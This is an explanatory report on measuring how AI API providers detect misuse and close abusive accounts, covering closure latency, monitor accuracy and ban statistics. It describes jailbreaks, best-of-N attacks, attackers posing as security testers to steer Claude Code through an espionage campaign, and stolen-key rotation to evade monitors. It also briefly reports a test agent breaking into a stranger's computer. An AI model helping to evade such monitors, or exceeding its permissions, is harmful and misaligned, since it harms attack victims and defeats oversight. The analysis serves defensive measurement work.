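# Measuring how well AI API providers detect and stop misuse

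## What can be measured when a provider polices its own API?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. The model runs on the company's own servers or on those of a cloud partner such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. Every request therefore passes through machines that the provider controls, and the provider can log it, block it or cut off the account that sent it. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it privately.

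Misuse occurs when a customer, or a user of the customer's product, uses a model for a purpose that the provider's rules forbid because it harms others. Standard examples are fraud, ransomware and help with chemical weapons. Providers say they watch for misuse and close the accounts of people who persist. Outsiders have little evidence to check this against because the providers hold most of the data.

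The figures discussed here do not apply to incidents in which a provider's own AI agents exceed their permissions. When an agent in a company's own test breaks into a stranger's computer, there is no abusive customer to find and no account to close. Anthropic names misuse and "autonomous misbehavior" as separate dangers in its September 2026 announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

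### One abusive request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for help making a chemical weapon. The request arrives with a key that ties it to an account, usually an organisation's. It may also carry an identifier for the individual end user. OpenAI recommends these identifiers in its developer guide to safety checks but does not require them, and Anthropic also leaves the choice to its customers. If a chatbot company with a million users sends no identifiers, the provider sees all of their requests as coming from a single account.

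Developers train their models to decline such requests, so the model itself may refuse. A refusal is otherwise an ordinary exchange, and nothing marks it as attempted abuse until a monitor reads it. A monitor is any classifier, model or human reviewer that checks traffic for misuse.

The customer now rewords the request until the model complies. This is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Real-time classifiers are meant to catch it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as specially prompted or trained versions of the company's model, Claude, each looking for one type of harm during the conversation. When a classifier flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer the answer elsewhere or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. OpenAI may hold an answer back while it runs further checks, and if the request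 fails them, the customer receives no text. The classifier's output then goes into a log. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and classifier outputs in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

How often a classifier blocks requests depends partly on how strict the company makes it. Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model have a "safety margin", meaning that they deliberately block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It says it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Such a change would increase the number of blocked requests even if customers behaved no differently.

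Some abuse is not visible in any single request, so providers also monitor offline, after the exchange is over. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Each variation may look like noise on its own. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. It also checks each account for unusual spikes in activity relative to typical usage.

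This stage leaves a flag on the account and, for as long as the provider keeps it, the traffic that led to the flag. Anthropic keeps traffic to its most capable models for at least 30 days, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a period of 55 days for the Gemini API. The retention period limits measurement as well as detection. If an investigator opens a case on day 60, the account's earliest abusive requests may be gone unless something flagged them at the time, and without those requests nobody can tell when the abuse began.

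Some cases then go to human review. Authorised Google employees read flagged prompts and outputs and confirm or correct the machine's classification. Microsoft does the same for the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud, where reviewers need a manager's approval to open the material. These reviews are perhaps the most useful record for measurement, because they pair a human judgement with the automated one. Anthropic has long had data for this kind of measurement. It said in an early policy statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, that it tracks metrics on customers who break its rules and that staff regularly audit its classifiers.

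The last step is action against the account. If an organisation repeatedly sends OpenAI high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated time, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. If the organisation has supplied user identifiers and OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks only that user. Google starts with an email, may then limit or suspend access, and reserves permanent closure for serious violations. These steps leave dated notices, stated reasons and sometimes an appeal with its result. The reasons matter because accounts are also restricted for causes other than misuse. For example, OpenAI restricts accounts that it suspects have been taken over, and may disable accounts whose owners do not complete a required age or identity check.

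### Campos's three indicators

Simeon Campos, an AI-safety researcher, asked in a short forum post which metrics would best show how good the monitoring and anti-misuse measures on APIs are. He gives no data or estimation method and doesn't define his key terms, but he names three concrete things that a provider could publish.

One measure is the average time a provider takes to close an account engaged in misuse. Campos thought that as long as this average is above one day, there is little chance of keeping state actors from using API models for much of their misuse, except where the misuse needs great scale. He did not explain why he chose one day, but his reasoning is presumably that a capable attacker can get a lot of help from an account in a day and then open another.

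He also asked for the logs of the five accounts or interactions that the provider ranks as most severe, because incident reports like those OpenAI and Microsoft had published on cyber misuse had helped him picture what was going on and how bad it was.

The remaining proposal was a monthly estimate of how many users have "meaningful jailbroken interactions", which can be read as exchanges where the safeguards failed and the answer gave real help with something harmful. Campos wanted the absolute number, to get a sense of how much people misuse the models. A rate could mislead here, because one user in 100,000 sounds negligible but amounts to 1,000 people among 100 million users.

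A dispute about open-weight models motivated all three. Much of the worry about releasing model weights rests on the assumption that open models are easier to misuse than closed ones. Campos was unsure how far this was true and wanted figures that would help settle it. He guessed that misuse requiring scale would rely on open models, while misuse requiring dangerous knowledge, as in chemistry and biology, would work best through APIs. If providers are slow to close accounts and jailbreaks are common, keeping a model behind an API gives less protection than its defenders suppose.

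In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) put open-weight models at about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, though every system tested could still be broken. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. These figures measure the effort needed to get past safeguards. They leave out the risk of losing the account afterwards, which Campos's closure time relates to and which someone running a model on their own machine does not face.

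### Four measures, on 1,000 accounts

Any claim that a monitor "works" combines several quantities that can change independently. In an invented example, a provider has 1,000 accounts, 25 of which are truly abusive, and its monitor flags 49.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Harmless | 39 | 936 | 975 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of accounts that are abusive in the period: 25 of 1,000, or 2.5%.
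- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of abusive accounts that the monitor flags: 10 of 25, or 40%.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless accounts that the monitor leaves alone: 936 of 975, or 96%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that are truly abusive: 10 of 49, or about 20%.

Even with a specificity of 96%, four in five flags here are false alarms because harmless accounts are so numerous. Precision therefore also depends on the mix of customers. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a monitor checking 1,000 accounts of which only 5 are abusive would flag 2 of those 5 and about 40 harmless accounts, for a precision near 5%.

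The provider cannot fill in the whole table from its own records. Once reviewers have checked the 49 flagged accounts, and assuming they judge correctly, it knows that 10 are abusive and 39 are harmless, which gives it precision. It can also approximate specificity by treating all 951 unflagged accounts as harmless, which gives 951 of 990, still 96%. To calculate sensitivity and prevalence, it would also have to count the 15 abusive accounts that the monitor missed, which are among the 951 that nobody has examined. Reviewing a random 100 of those would turn up one or two abusive accounts on average, too few for a firm estimate.

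### Activity, performance and outcome

An activity figure counts what the provider did, such as closing accounts, blocking requests or sending warnings. A performance figure compares what the provider did with the misuse there was to act on. Sensitivity, for example, is the share of misuse that the provider detected. An outcome figure would measure the harm that the safeguards prevented. Providers can produce activity figures from their records with little effort, but these are easily mistaken for performance figures.

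The example above shows why that fails. Suppose reviewers clear the 39 harmless accounts and the provider closes the 10 abusive ones, then six months later it closes 20. Three different changes could produce the same published increase. Abuse may have doubled to 50 accounts, with the monitor still catching 40% of them and now missing 30 instead of 15. The monitor may have improved, so that it catches 20 of the same 25 abusive accounts and misses only 5. Or the provider may have widened its rules, so that 10 of the 20 closures are for something it used to allow, while the 15 abusive accounts it originally missed carry on as before.

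Wider rules may explain the rise in Anthropic's bans. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy alone. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed its terms of service and its policy on supported countries, and the half-yearly total had risen from 690,000 to 1.45 million. An outsider cannot tell from the totals alone whether the rules widened or the new wording only made an existing practice explicit.

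Outcome is harder still to measure, because it depends on events that did not happen. To know how much harm it prevented by closing an account, a provider would have to know what the attacker would have achieved with the account and what the attacker then did with a rival's model or an open-weight one. The provider's logs cover neither, because they end when the account is closed. OpenAI conceded years ago, in an essay on language-model safety and misuse, that many of the risks and impacts "remain hard to measure" and are therefore hard to disclose accountably.

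Campos's proposals provide different kinds of evidence. Time to closure measures performance, but a provider can calculate it only for abusers it eventually catches. The monthly number of jailbroken users is closer to a measure of outcomes, but it counts failures of the safeguards, and many of those users may never hurt anyone. The severe-case logs show what kind of harm the numbers represent, but they are not a measurement.

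### Who sees which records

The provider sees more than anyone else, but less than it used to for some large customers. Under zero data retention, which is available to approved organisations, the provider does not keep prompts or answers after it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that automatically searches such a customer's stored traffic for patterns. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards likewise send flags straight to the customer and require no review by Anthropic employees. Under either scheme, judging whether a flag was right falls largely to the customer. With the table's figures, the provider would know that there were 49 flags but might never learn that 39 of them were false. Real-time checks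 remain in place, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that classifiers and enforcement still apply to all traffic, whatever the retention setting.

On Amazon Bedrock, the service through which AWS resells access to hosted models, the rules on who can see customer traffic changed within months. In a June 2026 copy of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS promised customers that detection was fully automated, with no human review and no storage of prompts or outputs, though it might share classifier metrics with model developers. That same month, Securosis (2026) reported that customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, for 30 days and with human review. By October AWS had rewritten its terms. It now stores Fable 5 traffic itself for up to 30 days, its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and it does not share the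 stored traffic with the developer. Any misuse figure from a developer therefore needs a note on whether it includes customers who came through a reseller.

Customers see only the enforcement that affects their own use of the API. A blocked customer has the safety message, the time and often a request ID, the details OpenAI asks for when someone disputes a block. A customer with many end users can see more. If an Azure customer sends user information with its requests, Microsoft offers it a running count and a list of potentially abusive users.

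Outside researchers cannot see other customers' traffic. They can attack a model from their own accounts and report what they find, and a few groups test models by agreement with the provider. Anthropic (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the evaluation group METR. This work can show that an attack works but not how many customers are using it.

The public sees only what companies choose or are legally required to release. Anthropic (2026) publishes half-yearly counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals on its transparency page, with links to reports on selected cases. The page includes no estimate of how many abusive accounts the company missed.

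## How quickly are abusive accounts closed?

To publish the average closure time that Campos asked for, a provider would have to decide when to start and stop timing, which kind of average to use, and how to treat abusive accounts that are still open. Any of these choices can change the result by days or weeks. Anthropic reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 on its transparency page but does not say how long those accounts had been in use, so evidence of how quickly it closes abusive accounts has to come from individual cases.

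### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose a customer first gets help with ransomware from a hosted model at 09:00 on a Monday. An offline monitor flags the account on Friday morning, a reviewer confirms the abuse early on Saturday, and the provider closes the account four hours later.

| Event | Time | Hours until closure |
|---|---|---|
| First abusive act | Monday 09:00 | 120 |
| First flag | Friday 09:00 | 24 |
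| Human confirmation | Saturday 05:00 | 4 |
| Closure | Saturday 09:00 | 0 |

The provider could truthfully say that it closed this account in five days, one day or four hours. The closure latency is five days, because the customer could use the model for all of that time. The shorter figures measure how fast the provider reacts once it has some information about the abuse.

The 120 hours divide into 96 hours of detection, 20 of review and 4 of enforcement. These times are worth publishing separately because they have different causes. Long detection times suggest that the monitor misses abuse or runs too rarely, while long review times suggest too few reviewers. Enforcement time depends mostly on policy. For example, OpenAI usually gives seven days' notice, which alone exceeds Campos's one-day bar, however quickly OpenAI detects the problem. A reasonable argument for the delay is that the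 account holder may be an honest business that needs time to find one abusive user among its customers.

A provider may also wait to learn more about an attacker before acting. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists working out who is behind the activity as a step before banning the accounts. In at least one large case, however, Anthropic banned accounts while it was still investigating.

The first flag sometimes comes from outside the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to one of them, a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya, and the research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to another, a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. If a provider measures closure time from when such a tip arrives, it can record a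 fast closure for an account that its own systems had missed for months.

Latency is best measured from the first abusive act, but that is also the hardest starting point to identify. Attackers often split a project into requests that look harmless one at a time, so a reviewer has to decide in retrospect which of them began the abuse. Deleted traffic adds an error that can only make the recorded latency too short. If an account has been abusive for longer than the provider keeps its traffic, the earliest abusive request a reviewer can find may be later than the real first one. This error will be largest for the accounts that lasted longest.

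The date an account was created is a poor substitute for the date misuse began, although it is easy to establish. Anthropic found that a group of Russian freelancers created their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began using Claude to develop an attack-drone swarm only in mid-May 2026. Measuring from account creation would add months of ordinary use to the time taken to close an account. The group used only one of its nine accounts for weapons work.

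A provider also has to choose when the measurement ends. It can measure until it closes each account or until it has closed every account it can link to the same operator, and it should say which. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, so closing one account would not have ended his access. When an attacker uses a key stolen from a legitimate customer, the measurement should end when that key stops working, and the customer's account may stay open.

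### Ten closed accounts and twelve open ones

Suppose a hypothetical provider has closed ten abusive accounts. They stayed open for 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 24, 72, 480 and 1,440 hours after their first abusive act.

Seven of the ten accounts closed within a day, and the median is 9 hours. The mean is 204 hours, or about 8.5 days, because two accounts that lasted 20 and 60 days make up most of the total. The provider meets Campos's one-day limit for the "average" if that means the median, but far exceeds it if that means the mean. Both are valid averages, since the median describes a typical closed account and the mean reflects the total time that abusers had access.

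If twelve more abusive accounts are still open after 60 days, the provider has closed 7 of 22 accounts within a day, or 32%. The open accounts are censored cases, meaning that their full latency is unknown but longer than 60 days. The median can't be calculated because fewer than half of the accounts have closed, nor can the mean, because twelve values are missing. A provider that leaves out the open accounts can still report a median of 9 hours.

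In this example the provider has watched every open account for the same 60 days, so a simple proportion is enough. Usually abuse starts at different times, and the provider has watched some accounts for months and others for hours. The standard method for such data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates the share of accounts still open after a time $t$ as

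$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is a time at which the provider closed at least one account, $d_i$ is the number it closed then, and $n_i$ is the number that were still open and under observation just before. Each bracket is the share of accounts that got past one closure time, and multiplying them gives the share that got past all of them. An account counts in $n_i$ for as long as the provider has watched it and then drops out, without being treated as closed.

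Suppose six of the twelve open accounts began their abuse ten hours before the data ends. The other six have been open for 60 days, as before.

| Hours since first abusive act | Open and under observation | Closed | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 21 | 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 86% |
| 4 | 19 | 1 | 82% |
| 6 | 18 | 1 | 77% |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 70% |
| 24 | 10 | 1 | 63% |
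| 72 | 9 | 1 | 56% |
| 480 | 8 | 1 | 49% |
| 1,440 | 7 | 1 | 42% |

Between hours 6 and 12, the number of accounts under observation falls from 17 to 11 because the six recent accounts drop out at hour 10. An estimated 37% of accounts close within a day, and the estimated median latency is 480 hours, or 20 days. Counting the six recent accounts as failures would lower the one-day figure to 32%, which is unfair to the provider because none of them has been abusive for a full day yet. Leaving them out would raise it to 44% (7 of 16), but this ignores the ten hours in which the provider failed to stop them.

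The method assumes that accounts that drop out of observation would have been closed at about the same rate as those that remain. This assumption fails when an attacker gets what he wants on the second day and never comes back. His account is no longer abusive, but the provider did not stop him. Treating such accounts as censored would credit the provider with closures it never made, so the provider should separately report the share of abusers who left on their own.

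A more basic difficulty is that a provider doesn't normally know about the twelve open accounts, since it would close them if it did. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Any latency calculated from a set like this would describe only accounts the company eventually caught, like the ten in the example. To learn about the others, a provider could take all accounts whose abuse began in, say, January, wait several months, and count the ones it found late. A random audit of unflagged accounts would show roughly how many it still had not found, and authorised testers could run accounts to supply cases with a known start time.

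Grouping accounts by the month in which their abuse began also keeps a provider from looking worse when it finds accounts it had missed. Suppose the provider with twelve accounts open for 60 days improves its monitor, finds all twelve and closes them that day. Its mean latency rises from 8.5 days to about 37 days, and its median from 9 hours to 60 days. The share of the 22 accounts closed within a day stays at 32%, because the twelve were already counted as not closed within a day.

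### Timelines from published cases

In the best-documented case of 2025, a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group") and attributes the operation to the Chinese state.

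Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over the following ten days as it identified them. Those ten days cover review and enforcement. Anthropic doesn't say when the group made its first abusive request, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long after that request it detected the campaign or closed the accounts. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of cyberattacks, dates the campaign to September 2025. If the campaign did begin that month, detection took about two weeks at most, but MITRE may have taken the date from Anthropic's report.

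Anthropic does explain part of the delay. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which kept them unnoticed for long enough to launch the campaign. In one example in the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness in a target's systems, and in another it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database. The group could have finished either task even if Anthropic had closed the account within a day.

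Anthropic's September 2026 report contains dozens of cases, but few have both a start and an end date. The report states some intervals, while others can only be inferred from the period it covers.

| Case | What Anthropic states | What the dates imply |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group (GTG-50014) | Used one stolen key for roughly three weeks | Latency of about three weeks for that key, if the abuse ended when the key stopped working |
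| French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) | Ran a campaign for a month on stolen keys | About a month for the operation, with no figure for any single key |
| Hacking group in Hunan, China (GTG-10007) | One automated workflow produced over a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month | At least a month of access |
| Russian drone-swarm developers (GTG-27005) | Began in mid-May 2026 | At most 15 weeks, since the report covers disruptions up to August |
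| Network of fake news sites (GTG-54002) | Near-identical articles appeared on 11 September 2025 | At least 11 weeks, since the report covers disruptions from December onwards |
| Platform serving virologists | A classifier blocked a request in May 2026, and bans followed the same month | At most 31 days from flag to closure |
| Avian influenza researcher | Used Claude for several weeks, discovered in May 2026 | Detection took weeks, if the early use was already abusive |

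The fake news case shows how easily an inferred interval can be wrong. Anthropic writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", the day the sites published the articles within three minutes of each other. This could mean that Anthropic noticed the network that day and took nearly three months to act, or that investigators later found evidence of that day's activity. Either way, at least 11 weeks passed between the abuse and the closure, but only on the first reading would most of that time be a delay in review.

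Anthropic doesn't say whether it cut off the stolen key that the ShinyHunters affiliates used for three weeks, whether the owner replaced it, or whether the attackers moved on. Only the first would count as a closure by the provider. The hacktivist's tool rotated between stolen keys and mixed his requests with those of the keys' real owners, which would have made unusual behaviour on each account harder for a monitor to detect.

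Some published periods show only how long activity was observed, not how long the accounts stayed open. Anthropic counted the messages of a fraudulent dating-app network over two weeks in April 2026, but the network may have had access for longer. The same is true of illicit distillation, in which a rival company covertly collects a model's answers to train its own. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a Hong Kong technology site's summary of Anthropic's report, gives periods of 10 days for Moonshot, 14 for DeepSeek, 17 for Zhipu and 20 for Xiaomi. In those 10 days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fake accounts, or about 56 per account. A provider could therefore close each account fairly quickly without reducing the total much.

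No case in the table documents an account being closed within a day of the first abusive act. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's usual speed, because the company chose its most notable cases, and an account closed within hours would rarely be among them. The cases do show that some serious abusers, including some that Anthropic links to governments, kept their access for weeks.

### Times reported under the Digital Services Act

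European law already requires some providers to publish response times. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online services report on how they moderate content, using templates set out in Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2835. Article 15 of the Act requires the median times for acting on orders from national authorities, acting on notices of illegal content, and deciding user complaints. When a provider moderates on its own initiative, such as by banning an account after its own classifier flags it, the article requires the number and type of measures but not the time taken.

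Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025. It includes only the features of Claude.ai, the company's chat service, that fall under the Act, and it excludes API customers. The report's overview gives no times, and Anthropic notes there that the templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Under Article 15, any medians in the completed templates would be measured from an order, a notice or a complaint, which in the ransomware example would mean starting the clock on Friday. The templates show that a regulator can require a median time in a fixed format. The Commission could also ask for the median time from the first abusive act to closure for bans that a provider initiates itself.

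### Comparison with intruders in computer networks

Computer security has a much longer record of measuring something similar, called dwell time, which is the number of days an attacker spends in a victim's network before being detected. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. According to a trade-press article carried by Fixed Intel, the median it reports fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The latest figure comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations.

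Dwell time ends at detection, so it corresponds to the 96 hours in the ransomware example and leaves out review and enforcement. Security firms reconstruct it from the victim's records, much as a provider would have to reconstruct the time of an account's first abusive act. Median dwell time excludes intruders nobody has found, just as a latency calculated from closed accounts excludes abusive accounts that are still open.

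The median depends heavily on which attackers are in the sample. Mandiant (2026) attributes the latest rise largely to a group of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often on network-edge devices that don't keep the usual security records. Endigest, an automated news digest, puts the average at 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get IT jobs under false identities. If that is right, the attackers most like the state actors Campos was worried about go undetected for almost nine times the overall median.

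After a decade of improvement, defenders still take a median of two weeks just to notice an intruder in their network. API providers ought to be faster, because all of an abuser's requests pass through their own servers, whereas a company under attack may have no records from the device the intruder is using. But an intruder has no business being in the network at all, while an abusive API customer is doing something that millions of others do legitimately, and may even be using a legitimate customer's key. The comparison makes the one-day bar look demanding.

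Average dwell time can also fall without any improvement in defence. If an extortionist locks a company's files and leaves a ransom note on his first day, the dwell time is one day, even though the defender did nothing to shorten it. Similarly, an API customer who sends a huge burst of abusive requests may set off an alarm within the hour, but only after getting everything he wanted.

### One day for every kind of misuse?

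How much harm an abuser can do in a day depends on what he needs from the model. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research from when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, considers two threats and expresses its limits as numbers of queries. For bioterrorism, Redwood imagines a small team of people who are not leading experts and keep getting stuck. It estimates that they would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which would take hundreds or possibly thousands of queries. Cybercrime is different because many thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. Redwood suggests that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require limiting criminal queries to about 100,000.

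A monitor can therefore miss most dangerous queries and still stop a bioterrorist. Redwood supposes that human reviewers can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and that each dangerous query from a skilled attacker has a 5% chance of being among them. If the attacker needs 100 queries, the chance that reviewers see none of them is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the provider catches him 99.4% of the time.

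The result depends on the attacker needing many queries. The same monitor catches an attacker 79% of the time if he needs 30 queries, but only 40% of the time if he needs 10. Redwood acknowledges in a footnote that between 1 and 30 very good answers might be dangerous. It doubts that they would help much, but says its conclusion might depend on this. The calculation also assumes that each query carries an independent 5% risk of detection. Wording that gets past a monitor once will probably get past it again, and Redwood accepts that its approach fails against someone who can consistently avoid detection.

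The calculation leaves out review time. Someone who sends a query every two minutes finishes 100 of them in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If review takes a day, the monitor may well flag them in time, but the provider will close the account too late. Anthropic recorded sustained rates of several operations per second in the GTG-1002 campaign, and at two requests per second a program gets through 100,000 in about 14 hours. The number of requests an attacker needs therefore gives little protection by itself within a day. This doesn't mean that one account could do $100 million of damage in a day, because Redwood meant its 100,000 as a limit for all cybercriminals together, and a single break-in by an AI agent can involve thousands of small requests.

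Anthropic's cases support a stricter standard for short tasks. In about an hour, one customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The draft had a hypothesis, an experimental design and a statistical plan, so closing the account that evening would have been too late to stop the work. Anthropic does not claim that this person intended harm, and its classifiers allowed the work because it had legitimate uses. Some of the break-ins in Anthropic's report took two to three hours.

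Fraud that relies on winning someone's trust takes longer. The dating-app network exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, or roughly 94 per person. Closing its accounts within a day would have interrupted most of those conversations, provided the operators couldn't continue from other accounts. Large engineering projects can also be interrupted. One Chinese operator developed 12 versions of a set of programs for jamming and suppressing air defences, and a consultant in Mali used Claude for most of the engineering on a national surveillance system. Closing such an account after a week could still remove a lot of help, but closing it after the work is finished achieves much less. The system in Mali ran on local models, which a ban could not affect.

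Campos was probably right that an average closure time above one day gives state actors time for a great deal of misuse. But a provider with an average of 20 hours could still be too slow to stop a network break-in or a few dangerous answers about biology. For long projects, his one-day threshold may be stricter than necessary, since closing an account after three days would still stop most of the work.

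### Counting useful answers before closure

A better measure of exposure would be the number of meaningful jailbroken interactions an abuser has before losing access. Two of Anthropic's biology cases show how this differs from measuring time. The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers had blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher was left with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged gave limited, mostly clerical help. The orthopoxvirus application took an hour on a far stronger model. The first case is much worse when measured in hours, but it may well have involved less useful help.

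Blocked requests would count as zero. This matters for the platform that served virologists, where Anthropic found evidence that its classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the original request for help. The operators could still try again until they were banned, but they received no answers to that request.

A rough formula shows what drives the count. Assume that each query has a probability $p$ of raising a flag, that the attacker sends $q$ queries an hour, that all of them get useful answers, and that review and enforcement together take $r$ hours. The expected number of useful answers before closure is then about

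$$\frac{1}{p} + q\,r$$

If each query has a 5% chance of being flagged, as in Redwood's figure, the first flag comes on average at the 20th query. If review and enforcement then take six hours, an attacker typing 30 queries an hour gets another 180 answers, for a total of about 200. A program sending two queries per second gets another 43,200. Nearly all of the answers come after the flag in both cases, so a faster response would greatly reduce the total, while a better monitor would hardly change it.

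The provider could remove most of the second term by suspending an account as soon as the monitor flags it, but this would also suspend honest customers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per query, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries a month has a 63% chance of being wrongly suspended at least once that month, if the errors are independent. As a compromise, Redwood proposes pausing users only when many of their queries are waiting for human review. This would soon stop an attacker who needs hundreds of answers, but might miss one who needs only five.

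Open accounts complicate this measure too. If an abuser has obtained 40 useful answers and still has access, his final total is unknown but at least 40. The Kaplan-Meier method can handle this when applied to answers instead of hours. A provider could then publish, for instance, the estimated share of biology abusers it stops before their tenth useful answer and the share of fraud operations it stops before their thousandth. Reviewers would have to judge which answers were useful, and could do so only for traffic the provider had kept.

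## What do counts of closed accounts show if users can come back?

Anthropic's half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and overturned bans go back to the second half of 2024.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
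| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Anthropic rounds its totals, so the ratios in the last two columns are approximate. In the first half of 2026 it banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, or about 63,000 a day. Its staff can't have investigated more than a small share of these individually, so most of the bans were probably automated.

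Wider rules may have contributed to the rise to 1.45 million in late 2025, but they do not explain the much larger jump that followed, because Anthropic listed the same grounds for a ban in January 2026 as in July. The earlier fall to 690,000 also came without a change in the grounds. Since at least February 2025, Anthropic had listed only violations of its Usage Policy.

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump. It may have gained customers, faced more fake accounts or started closing them automatically at sign-up. The networks of fake accounts it has publicly described are too small to explain much of the increase. The largest had about 25,000 accounts, or 0.2% of the total.

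The total also combines accounts banned for very different reasons. Anthropic's help page for appeals lists both repeated violations of the Usage Policy and creating an account from an unsupported location as reasons for a ban. An account created in an unsupported country to get help with homework therefore counts the same as one used by a ransomware gang. The 832 cyber cases that Anthropic analysed come from a year in which it closed at least 1.45 million accounts, though it included only cases with enough detail to study.

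Splitting the total by the rule each customer broke would be of limited help. In May 2026, Anthropic banned researchers who had used Claude to design toxins, work that could produce either medicines or weapons. Anthropic cited its regional policy as the reason, so these accounts would be counted with those of people who merely live in an unsupported country.

A breakdown of bans by type of harm and method of detection would be more useful than a total, and Anthropic already does something similar for child abuse material. Of the 15,079 reports it made to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known material and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. Anthropic doesn't break down its ban total this way. It also doesn't separate API customers from users of the Claude.ai chat service, or state whether banning an organisation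 with 50 members counts as one ban or 50.

### How many bans were mistakes?

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that a provider wrongly closes. Anthropic publishes neither the number of harmless accounts nor the number of them it closed, so the last column of the table, which rose from 3% to 11%, does not measure this rate.

These figures can be far apart, as the invented provider with 1,000 accounts shows. Its monitor flagged 49 accounts, 39 of them harmless. Suppose the provider closes all 49 without review. Ten owners appeal, and reviewers reinstate the four whose accounts were harmless.

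- Overturns per appeal: 4 of 10, or 40%.
- Share of bans that were wrong: 39 of 49, or about 80%.
- False-positive rate: 39 of 975 harmless accounts, or 4%.

The share of Anthropic's bans that were wrong is very uncertain. If the 42,000 overturned bans were all mistakes, and the only ones, 0.4% of bans in the first half of 2026 were wrong. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed ones, the share was 11%, or about 1.2 million bans.

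The true share is probably well below 11%, because honest customers who depend on an account have more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts, who can open another. Still, some honest customers will give up. Anthropic requires them to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and it warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Slow replies also mean that some bans are overturned in a later half-year than the one in which they were issued.

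The higher overturn rate could mean that automated bans have become less accurate, reviewers have become more lenient, or fewer abusers are appealing. Overturned bans as a share of all bans tripled, from 0.12% to 0.37%, which makes it more plausible that automated bans have become less accurate, but does not prove it.

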